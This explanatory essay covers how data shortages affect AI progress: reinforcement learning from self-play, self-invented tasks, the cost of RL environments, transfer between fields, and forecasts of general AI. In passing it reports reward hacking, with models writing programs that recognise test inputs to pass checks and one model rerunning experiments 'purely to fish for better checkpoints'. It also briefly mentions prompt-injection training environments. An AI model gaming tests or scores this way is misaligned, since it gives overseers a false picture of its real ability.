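Games were the first tasks where practice was shown to replace human examples entirely. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned Go from databases of human games, while its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned by playing against themselves, as *Learning to Play* (2026) describes. AlphaZero used one design to become stronger than the other leading programs at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It mastered chess in four hours of training, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*.

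Games suit this method unusually well because they have clear winners and a computer can simulate a move with very little computation. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second. A program that plays against itself also always has an opponent of its own strength, so it doesn't win every game or lose every game.

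A language model can't start from nothing in the same way. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a model has far too many possible outputs, and that an untrained one would almost never earn a reward. Developers therefore begin reinforcement learning with a model that has already learned from human text.

### At most one bit per attempt

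A pass-or-fail score carries very little information. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in one score is its entropy, as *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) sets out:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals one bit. At a success rate of 1% it is

H(0.01) = 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.081 bits

When only 1% of attempts succeed, a success is very informative, but the other 99% are expected failures that add little information. The average is 0.081 bits per attempt, the same as at a 99% success rate.

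In Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares this with learning from text, where he estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of training. An attempt of 10,000 tokens then compares with 10,000 tokens of text as follows:

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Bits per token | Information in the same amount of text |
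|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.0001 | 30,000 times as much |
| 1% or 99% | 0.081 | 0.000008 | about 370,000 times as much |

The gap widens on harder tasks because they take longer. An attempt of a million tokens still ends in one verdict, so text of the same length would provide at least three million times as much information.

GRPO also wastes most of its attempts when success is rare. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, there is an 85% chance that all 16 attempts fail (0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85), in which case the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore need a steady supply of tasks that the current model can solve some of the time.

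Ord warns against reading too much into these figures. They are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a score that gives partial credit can carry more than one bit. The information also differs in value, since whether a solution worked is nearly always worth knowing, unlike the exact wording of a hasty online comment. A few bits can help a lot if the model already has the right skills. For example, ten bits are enough to pick the best of 1,000 known strategies.

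### How performance grows with compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) measuring the returns to RL. They found that the share of held-out problems a model solves, R, follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, A is the ceiling on that share, C is the RL compute, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. The longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of that run closely predicted the second half.

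The ceiling depends on the method and the model. In one earlier recipe, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. A much larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's results with one-sixth as much RL compute.

Khatri and colleagues reused the same set of about 53,000 problems instead of adding new ones, and the model produced new attempts on each pass. *Learning from Less* (2026) reports that Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found that using each problem up to 25 times works nearly as well as using new ones. Ordinary text starts to lose its value after about four passes. Problems also become less useful once the model can usually solve them. When Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped problems that the model solved at least 90% of the time, the model's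 performance ceiling rose, because the easy problems had been taking up compute without teaching it much.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord is less optimistic about the returns. He used OpenAI's published charts for its reasoning models o1 and o3 to estimate that raising a score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times more RL compute. Letting the model reason for 100 times longer achieves the same gain. Scaling up RL was still worthwhile because it started so small that it added little to total training compute. If RL grows from 1% to 10% of the compute used for text prediction, the total rises by only 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. In October 2025 Ord concluded that the period when RL could grow with little effect on total compute was nearly over.

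RL doesn't remove the need for text either. Shen and colleagues trained small models on human chess games, then used RL to teach them chess puzzles. They tried 36 combinations of the two stages. The loss after the first stage predicted how well a model would do after a given amount of RL, and models trained on more game tokens also improved faster during RL. The same pattern held for a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. If it holds for leading models, a shortage of text would also slow the gains from RL.

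However, the best share of compute to give RL rose as budgets grew. For a chess model with 20 million parameters, it rose from 5% to 32%. A developer on the data-limited path would be shifting compute towards RL anyway.

### Tasks that models invent

If models could also write the tasks, the supply would no longer depend on people. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this with short computer programs. Each task involves a program, an input and the resulting output, and the model has to work out one of the three from the other two. When the program is missing, the model is given several pairs of inputs and outputs. Running the code in Python checks both that a task makes sense and that an answer is right.

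One model both proposes tasks and solves them. Its reward for proposing a task is 1 minus its average success rate on that task, or zero if it always succeeds or always fails. This trains the model to propose tasks it can only just solve.

Zhao and colleagues started with one trivial example program and a 7-billion-parameter model that had already trained on a lot of code. Practice on tasks the model invented raised its average score on programming tests from 56.6% to 61.6%, and on mathematics tests from 23.9% to 39.1%. Its overall average of 50.4% was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 human-selected problems. That lead is small, since some of the tests have only 30 questions. With a Llama model, practice on human-selected mathematics problems worked slightly better than practice on self-invented tasks. The gains grew with the size of the starting model,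 from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion, so the "zero" in the paper's title refers only to the data used in the reinforcement learning stage.

The process can fail without a program like Python to check the answers. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Zero, in which one copy of a model writes mathematics questions and another answers them. R-Zero treats the most common answer as correct. The share of questions that made sense fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

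R-Zero's filter made this worse. It kept questions on which the model's answers partly disagreed, treating disagreement as a sign of suitable difficulty, but answers can also disagree because a question is missing a condition. After filtering, only 28% of the fifth round's questions made sense. Many were also repetitive, with three types making up 60% of a sample. The average score on mathematics tests rose from 46.2% to 49.1% by the third round, then fell to 34.6% by the tenth.

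Li and colleagues kept the model improving for all ten rounds, reaching 51.9%. They first taught it to reject flawed questions, then discouraged repetition by comparing each new question with eight others. A question of a type that makes up 30% of the batch has a 6% chance of passing that test. But a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, supplied the examples of flawed questions, so the system did not improve entirely by itself.

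R-Zero's decline is typical. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes similar systems that improve quickly and then collapse as their tasks become trivial or impossible. The theoretical reason, given in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), is that a closed loop cannot add information on its own. Running Python code adds outside information, but only about what programs do, so a model can't learn from it how a hospital handles its records.

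### The supply of good tasks

No program can quickly score most kinds of work, such as a negotiation or a business plan, and even software is hard to score automatically. Reed notes that the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks. A model that practises against such a grader learns to pass the tests, whether or not its code is good.

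Models also find ways to cheat. A model asked to write a program that passes certain tests, for example, can write one that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Zhao and colleagues guarded against this by scoring programs on examples that the model had not seen. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter. Their article, *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, reports that this kind of cheating was a top concern. Preventing it takes many rounds of revision, which makes it hard to produce more tasks without losing quality.

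Trajectory Labs builds RL environments, the task settings in which models practise, for several leading developers. Its chief executive, Peter McIntyre, told Transformer that a shortage of experts severely limits the supply of these environments. Some train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Designing the attacks takes skilled security testers, and McIntyre says there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". He warns that companies that try to expand too quickly will "just produce slop".

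Developers are nevertheless spending heavily on environments. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's spending at tens of millions of dollars a year under contracts signed in 2025, with growth of three- to fivefold projected into 2026. The first figure comes from reported discussions and the second is an investment firm's estimate, so neither establishes what Anthropic actually spent. Environments are also spreading from mathematics and code to office tasks such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets.

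Running the tasks is expensive too. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens:

64 × 500,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480

Using the task in five training runs would bring the total to $2,400. Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits when developers pay for better ones, but its argument is sensible. When practice costs this much, a badly designed task wastes more money than the developer paid for it. Reed adds that each of the company's environments takes one engineer about a week to build and fixes a single weakness in a model. At that rate, the supply of tasks depends on the number of engineers, even though more compute allows more attempts at each task.

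### New skills or more reliable old ones?

RL would need fewer tasks if each one taught the model something broadly useful, but many researchers doubt that this happens. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarises one prominent view, that RL mainly makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. The evidence is that a model trained with RL does better than the original on the first try, but the original often catches up when both get hundreds of tries.

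In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this with up to 1,024 tries per problem. They trained Qwen3-14B, an Alibaba model, with RL on 48,000 mathematics problems.

| Test | First try, before and after RL | Within 1,024 tries, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| BoxNet, a planning task | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |

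Only the first row fits the sceptical view. The AIME results are weak evidence either way, since each year's test has 30 problems and both changes in the last column amount to two problems. The BoxNet result is more informative, because the original model failed on most problems even with 1,024 tries.

Cheng and colleagues also compared how the two models solved problems. In 16 tries at a question, the model used an average of 2.7 strategies after RL, down from 3.2 before. But 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. The original might have found those strategies with more tries, so this does not prove that RL created them. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in chess. RL strengthened moves the model already preferred on easy puzzles, and on hard ones it could bring out correct moves that had been almost absent.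 It also reinforced some wrong moves.

The distinction may matter less to a developer than it seems. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries is useless if nobody can tell which try is right, so training it to solve the problem reliably makes it more capable.

### Transfer to other fields

The same experiments show how far training in mathematics helps elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 3 12B the same mathematics training and tested both models on 14 tests outside mathematics. Qwen improved on eight and got worse on six. Gemma improved on only four. These are some of the results:

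| Test | Qwen before → after | Gemma before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling other software) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

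One of Qwen's failures on the tool test shows how training can hurt performance. When asked for facts about axolotls, the original model made one correct database request and stopped. The trained model made the same request, but then made up the rest of the exchange and repeated its requests, so the grader marked it wrong. Long reasoning helps in mathematics but not in a task that calls for a single command.

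Ord expects narrowness to be the main drawback of RL. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at single games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Text prediction, by contrast, covers everything people write about. The *Absolute Zero* results are evidence against the most pessimistic version of this view, since practice with code improved mathematics scores by 15 points. But mathematics and programming are closely related, and both have answers that a computer can check.

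Tom Davidson of Forethought is more optimistic. He told Transformer that an AI able to learn many digital skills quickly would probably have an efficient general way of learning, which would carry over to new fields even if the particular skills did not. Today's experiments can't show whether he is right, because they train current models with current algorithms. They do suggest that, for now, developers who want a model to be good at law or medicine will need tasks in those fields.

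### Beyond the human level

AI has already solved a problem that people could not, in a field where answers can be checked. OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations settled a question that had defeated mathematicians, and copying existing proofs would not have been enough to settle it. Ord had argued that RL is better suited than imitation to this kind of advance, because a checker rewards any method that works, including one that no person has tried.

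It is less clear how much RL contributed. Its role is well documented for the proof-writing program AlphaProof, but AlphaProof only reached medallist level in a competition for school students. The Navier–Stokes proof took thousands of agents, so the amount of computing during the search must have mattered. OpenAI's text predictors had also improved a great deal since GPT-4. Measuring RL's contribution would require repeating the search with the same model before its RL training.

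## How forecasts of general AI have treated data

Most forecasts of general AI start from compute. They include data as an extra cost, as part of a trend that the forecaster expects to continue, or not at all, so it is often hard to tell how much an unlimited supply would change the predicted date.

### Two forecasts from 2020

Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) projected how larger successors of GPT-3 would do on the tests in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. Finnveden plotted the scores of eight models against their loss, extended the trend, and used Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law to estimate the compute needed to reach each loss. Near-perfect scores seemed more likely than not once training compute had grown by a factor of 100,000 to a million. Finnveden thought a model at that level could automate customer service and routine research assistance, but probably not most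 of the economy.

The projection soon required more than the trillion or so tokens that Finnveden counted in Common Crawl. Google's index, 40 million scanned books, and video offered more, so Finnveden judged that developers could go at least ten times further. After that, poorer sources might make training up to ten times more expensive. This is equivalent to a relative token value of q = 0.1, or a delay of 1.4 years if compute grows fivefold a year. Common Crawl was much less limiting than this suggested, since Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 times as many tokens as Finnveden had counted there.

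Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, gave data a much larger role. TAI stands for transformative AI, which for Cotra meant AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster. In the versions of the forecast that Cotra trusted most, which assume a neural network comparable to the human brain, the compute needed to train it is

C = F × H × 1,700 × N^0.8

F is the number of operations the model uses for one second of thought at human speed, and 1,700 × N^0.8 is the number of training examples that a model with N parameters needs. H is the effective horizon length, the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This is the time it takes to read one token for text prediction, and Cotra put it at an hour for learning an unfamiliar video game.

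With Cotra's central values, F = 10¹⁶ and N = 3 × 10¹⁴, the model needs about 650 trillion examples. The horizon then decides everything else:

| Effective horizon | Training compute | Experience needed, at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.5 × 10³⁰ | 21 million years |
| 1 hour | 2.3 × 10³⁴ | 74 billion years |
| 1 year | 2.1 × 10³⁸ | 650 trillion years |

If each example were one token, the model would need about twice the 300 trillion usable tokens of human text. No recorded data could be enough at the longer horizons. Cotra imagined simulated agents that compete and cooperate over episodes lasting several years of the agents' own time. The long-horizon forecasts therefore already include an unlimited automatic supply of data, and producing that data requires the compute to run the simulation.

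Cotra took long horizons seriously because transformative AI would probably need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. DeepMind's AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, while professionals master the game in a few years. Standard training methods had not become dramatically more data-efficient in decades, so Cotra expected researchers to train models that learn how to learn. Evolution gave animals that ability over generations lasting months or years, and checking whether an artificial learner has improved might also take months or years.

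But there were reasons to expect shorter horizons. Human feedback can substitute for results that take a long time to arrive, and a model can build a long argument out of short steps. OpenAI's Dota program played well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about 20 minutes.

Cotra's median date was 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). A reader who put all the weight on short horizons, and changed some other settings slightly, got 2041. The range of horizons would matter less at the recent pace, since compute growing fivefold a year covers the whole distance from the table's top row to its bottom row in about ten years. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* discusses an analysis which found that Cotra had underestimated how fast effective compute would grow. (Effective compute is compute adjusted for better software.)

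### The data wall and projections to 2030

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He added up the expected gains from more compute, better algorithms and removing obstacles that keep models from using their existing abilities. He left data out of that sum and separately discussed the "data wall" that developers faced as they ran out of web text. He guessed that they would get past it with synthetic data, self-play and reinforcement learning, but he saw a real chance that progress would stall. Uncertainty about data widened his range of possible dates but didn't change his central estimate.

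Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimates that the largest training run feasible by 2030 will use about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, but it does not forecast general AI. It compares four constraints: electricity, chips, data and signal delays between chips. Data would allow runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² operations, so electricity and chips looked like tighter limits. The upper part of the data range looks too high for language models, because it includes images and video, which later experiments found hardly help a model predict text.

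Another Epoch AI project, *Direct approach*, links human-level ability to loss. If nobody can tell a model's writing from that of competent people, the model is in some sense at least as competent as they are. On average, each token gives an ideal judge an amount of evidence equal to the excess loss, so reaching odds of 10 to 1 takes about

ln 10 ÷ excess loss

tokens. With the Chinchilla formula and the corrected constants, that is 106 tokens when the stock of text runs out, and 217 for an infinitely large model trained on that stock.

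If a model must pass for human over a 5,000-token essay, and a human judge needs ten times as much text as an ideal judge to detect it, the model's excess loss must fall to 0.0046. With unlimited data and compute growing fivefold a year, the largest runs would reach that level around 2034. With fixed data they would never reach it, because the data penalty alone is 0.0106. On this definition of general AI, an unlimited supply would be essential. But the method gives only an upper bound on the training required, because a model could do most jobs well long before its essays could pass for human with every reader.

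### AI 2027 and the shortage of long records

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a scenario in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and artificial superintelligence by the end of that year. A superhuman coder is an AI that does the coding for AI research 30 times faster than a company's best engineer, and the company can run 30 copies of it for each research engineer on 5% of its compute.

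The forecast behind the scenario extends a trend in time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The research group METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years on METR's tasks, which they equated with six months on real projects.

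The length of task that AI can complete would have to double 14.3 times to grow from one hour, about the level of early 2025, to ten years, counting 2,000 working hours a year. At seven months per doubling, that would take 8.3 years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, which the forecasters gave a 40% to 45% chance, the total falls to 4.5 years. If the first doubling also takes only four months, the total is 2.6 years, which would mean late 2027. The calculation does not include data. The forecasters assume that developers will find suitable data for ever longer tasks, and in the scenario developers generate synthetic data and pay people to record themselves at work.

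According to one reply to *AI 2027*, hardly any training data is on the scale of a long project. A coder on a six-month project has to keep track of papers, code, experimental results and feedback totalling about 2.4 million tokens, or perhaps 1 million after summarising. Most training documents are a few thousand tokens long. On this view, a model trained on short documents will not learn to manage long projects, just as a model trained only on three-word phrases would not learn to write paragraphs.

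Long books would not be enough either. The model needs workflows, the full sequence of drafts, failed experiments and corrections that led to a result. It can learn what papers look like from finished research papers, but to learn how one experiment suggests the next, it also needs the earlier work behind them. Models can't write such records themselves because they can't yet do long projects. This reply puts the delay at anything from a few years to several decades, depending on how many records a model needs and how well companies have kept theirs.

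Part of the argument rests on how language models use their input. When a model processes a token, it divides a fixed amount of attention among the n tokens before it, so the average share is 1/n. A relevant token can still get far more than the average, because each share is proportional to e^s, where s is the token's relevance score. A token that scores ln n above all the others gets about half of the attention, and for a million tokens ln n is only 13.8. Long inputs are hard for models in practice, but dividing a fixed amount of attention doesn't make them impossible to handle.

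Time horizons have kept growing since. Clark's *Automating AI Research* gives METR's figures as about 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026. The increase from one hour to 12 took about a year, or roughly three to four months per doubling. So a shortage of month-long records did not stop models from doing a day's work. The shortage could still matter later, since six months of work is about 1,000 hours, or six or seven more doublings. Developers may also have bought or recorded long workflows without announcing it, in which case the trend continued because they had the data it needed.

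Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates a more than 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. He bases this forecast on trends in many benchmarks and does not treat data as a separate factor. He argues that AI can reach this point without first inventing radical ideas, because most AI progress comes from scaling systems up and fixing whatever breaks.

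Kokotajlo and his colleagues released a new model in December 2025. It forecasts when AI will reach several milestones, from replacing a company's whole coding staff to matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its main quantity is effective compute, which grows with training compute and software research. The model has no separate term for data, so better data have to be counted as better software. According to Transformer, Kokotajlo had by then moved his expected dates a few years later, and he has since moved them 11 months earlier.

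### Data progress inside algorithmic progress

Forecasters often call every improvement that does not come from compute "algorithmic progress". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as reducing the training compute needed for a given capability through better algorithms or data, and calls the name a bit of a misnomer. If most of the improvement comes from data, forecasts that extrapolate it have been assuming a steady supply of better data.

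In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren (2025) argues from experience in the field that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, which Beren attributes almost entirely to larger datasets aimed at the skills that people test. Llama 2 could probably answer more questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. Beren compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have drilled it for an exam since birth.

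This made Beren expect general AI slightly later. If developers must pay experts to demonstrate each skill and build a practice environment for each task, their models still lack the ability to learn that general AI would need. Covering all human skills this way would be very slow and expensive. Others disagree, arguing from the same facts that a company could automate most jobs within a decade or so by repeatedly finding missing skills, building data for them and retraining, even if its models never learned as efficiently as people. AI could also take over more and more of the work of finding those skills, building the data and retraining.

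Beren proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data to separate the effects of design and data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports such a test. It combined model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, trained models with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute saved for the same score | Gain per year |
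|---|---|---|
| New data | 12.0 times | 1.51 times |
| New model recipe | 3.7 times | 1.24 times |
| Both | about 15 times | 1.57 times |

The last total, calculated from the yearly figure, is far below the 44-fold gain that would result if the two improvements multiplied. Much of the new recipe's gain on old data therefore seems to disappear when the data are better.

The experiment used about a hundred-millionth of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra, and data quality may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Many improvements in model design also help only at large scale. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from the MIT FutureTech group, attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains in text-prediction training to improvements of this kind. However, it measures efficiency by loss, which may not capture the benefit of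 data that help a model do useful tasks.

The larger data's share of software progress, the more a milestone would be delayed if data stopped improving. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and software improves threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. The separate 12-fold and 3.7-fold figures imply that data account for two thirds of the software gain on a logarithmic scale. If data stopped improving, software would improve only 1.46-fold a year and effective compute would grow 7.3-fold. A milestone three years away would then take about 4.1 years.

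Automatic collection would not necessarily prevent that delay. Most of the text collections in the test are selections from the same Common Crawl archive, so the gains came from choosing text better, and adding more unselected pages would not have helped in the same way. The team also notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that AI researchers could speed up this work by training small models on different selections and keeping whichever selection works best.

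### Davidson's three phases

Tom Davidson's September 2026 essay for Forethought examines data in far more detail than the forecasts above. He applies his distinction between quantity, quality and coverage to three phases of progress. In the first, developers scale up current methods until AI matches people at AI research. In the second, which he calls a software intelligence explosion, AI improves its own software inside a data centre. In the third, AI learns the jobs of the wider economy.

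He expects data to matter most before AI matches human researchers. Developers already gain less from more text-prediction training because data is limited in quantity and quality. Coverage could be the larger problem, because there is plenty of code to learn from but little data that shows good research judgement. If skills learned through RL continue to transfer poorly, developers may have to create data for most parts of an AI researcher's job, by recording screens or building many practice tasks. He concludes that this might significantly delay the automation of AI research.

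He doesn't expect the quantity of data to matter during the software explosion. Software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. But the quality of data becomes harder to improve. Today developers get high-quality data from people, for instance by paying former bankers to build financial models. Once AI surpasses the best experts, it has to produce better examples than any that exist, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time.

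Coverage also suffers from what Davidson calls a paradigm tax. Models learned about the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it. AI could then fall back below human level at research using the new design until it has generated a similar body of examples or become better at learning from a few.

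Davidson argues that these handicaps slow the explosion but don't stop it from accelerating. For example, if three successive advances that would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months each take 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, and each is still quicker than the last. He would be surprised if data more than doubled the length of the whole process.

This depends on the handicap staying about the same size. If the advances took 1, 1.5 and 2.25 times as long as expected, each would take 12 months and there would be no acceleration. Davidson expects a constant handicap, reasoning that losing the supply of human examples makes every later step harder by roughly the same amount. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it, because no AI has yet made such a series of advances.

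For the last phase, his argument relies on the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm can train a network to master either game. The Transformer was first used for text and now handles images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savannah, but it also works for string theory. He argues that an algorithm that AI develops on digital tasks should therefore also work on jobs in the physical world, especially if developers check it on increasingly unfamiliar tasks as they go.

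Davidson expects the explosion to produce an algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does, whether through better training, learning within a long context, synthetic data or a new approach. Collecting the examples would then be quick. He estimates 300 years of experience per job, based on 1,000 people recording their work for four months (about 333 years in total). Firms might refuse to share such records, but an AI company could pay them more than their expected profits or train a model that only the firm may use. He guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion.

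There is already some evidence that AI models can learn from little experience. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. A single game is a narrow test, but ten playthroughs are very few by the standards of AI training.

### Reed and Patel on experience that nobody has recorded

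Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, doubts that the explosion would start so easily. He told Transformer that AI research is a collection of skills that people learn through experience. Researchers design experiments, coordinate dozens of projects, run computing clusters the size of small cities and depend on others who make the chips. Experts use much of this knowledge without ever having written it down, so a more efficient learner would have no record of it to learn from. Some of it doesn't exist yet, because nobody has run the studies that would produce it.

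Reed imagines every employee of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, explaining the job aloud and helping whenever the AI gets stuck. He thinks developers would need months of recordings to begin, that their first attempt would fail, and that learning to use this new kind of data would take still longer. Such delays could add several years. He also expects automated researchers to be weakest at finding new paradigms, which is the step Davidson needs for his efficient learner.

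The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suspects that developers will have to gather "mind-stretching amounts" of step-by-step records of experts at work for each skill they want a model to have. The supply of experts limits how fast companies can produce such records, as the builders of RL environments have already found. Plain recordings of people at work may be too unstructured for current training methods to use.

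To generate good synthetic data about a messy real-world setting, a model has to understand the setting, but it needs data from that setting to understand it. Sceptics cite self-driving cars as their main precedent. Developers improved the cars through repeated practice, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero, but progress took decades instead of hours because safety limited how quickly they could test each version on the road. Davidson's side answers that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so a far more efficient learner is possible.

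Davidson and Reed both think that missing data could delay the automation of AI research, and that a better learning algorithm would change what happens afterwards. They disagree mainly about whether AI trained on today's data could discover that algorithm. If it could, an unlimited supply of data would save time mostly before the discovery. Otherwise, developers would need varied new data in field after field, and automatically collected data would help only if it captured what experts know.

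### A test of whether AI can find new training methods

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment relevant to this disagreement. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours and asked them to invent a training method that would beat a strong baseline. They compared the results with SDPO, a method humans recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

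On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but its method slowed training, and at equal running times the figure fell to 15%. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying earlier techniques. Fable 5 found no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

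This tests Davidson's hopes fairly directly, because SDPO is a form of self-distillation, which he lists among the promising routes to sample efficiency. The outcome fits Reed's view of what automated researchers are bad at. It is also evidence against Clark's optimism about the engineering side of research, since newer models that already knew the method still fell short. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similarly negative conclusion from two case studies.

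The experiment does not refute Davidson, because the explosion Davidson describes begins only when AI matches human researchers, and these models clearly did not. It covers only one invention and a limited budget, and Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. It also does not show that the models fell short for lack of data. One could test Reed's explanation by training one copy of a model on detailed records of researchers at work and giving it the same task as a copy trained without them.

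### Warnings of a slowdown and the capabilities record

Several forecasters predicted that a shortage of data would be holding AI back by now. In 2022 Hobson thought a plateau of more than a decade was plausible, and Villalobos and colleagues projected that high-quality text would run out in 2024. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which according to Clark combines results on more than 40 benchmarks, shows no such pause. The best score began to rise faster in April 2024, and in September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra and ahead of the earlier trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied that score.

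Other warnings concern later years. A forum post that shares Beren's essay, *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, predicts that progress will slow once data run out between 2028 and 2031. Another estimate is that text will not limit the largest training runs until about 2029. The index through 2026 cannot count against either forecast.

The index is also a poor guide to skills that are hard to score. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the organisation's standard for an employee. One possible explanation is that developers have plenty of data for benchmark-like tasks and much less for ordinary jobs, but there could be many others.

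The index also cannot show what more data would have done. Its rising scores already include the effects of the expert demonstrations, synthetic text and RL that developers turned to as good web text became scarcer. Even if an unlimited supply would have raised the best score by 18 points a year instead of 14, the published scores would be the same.
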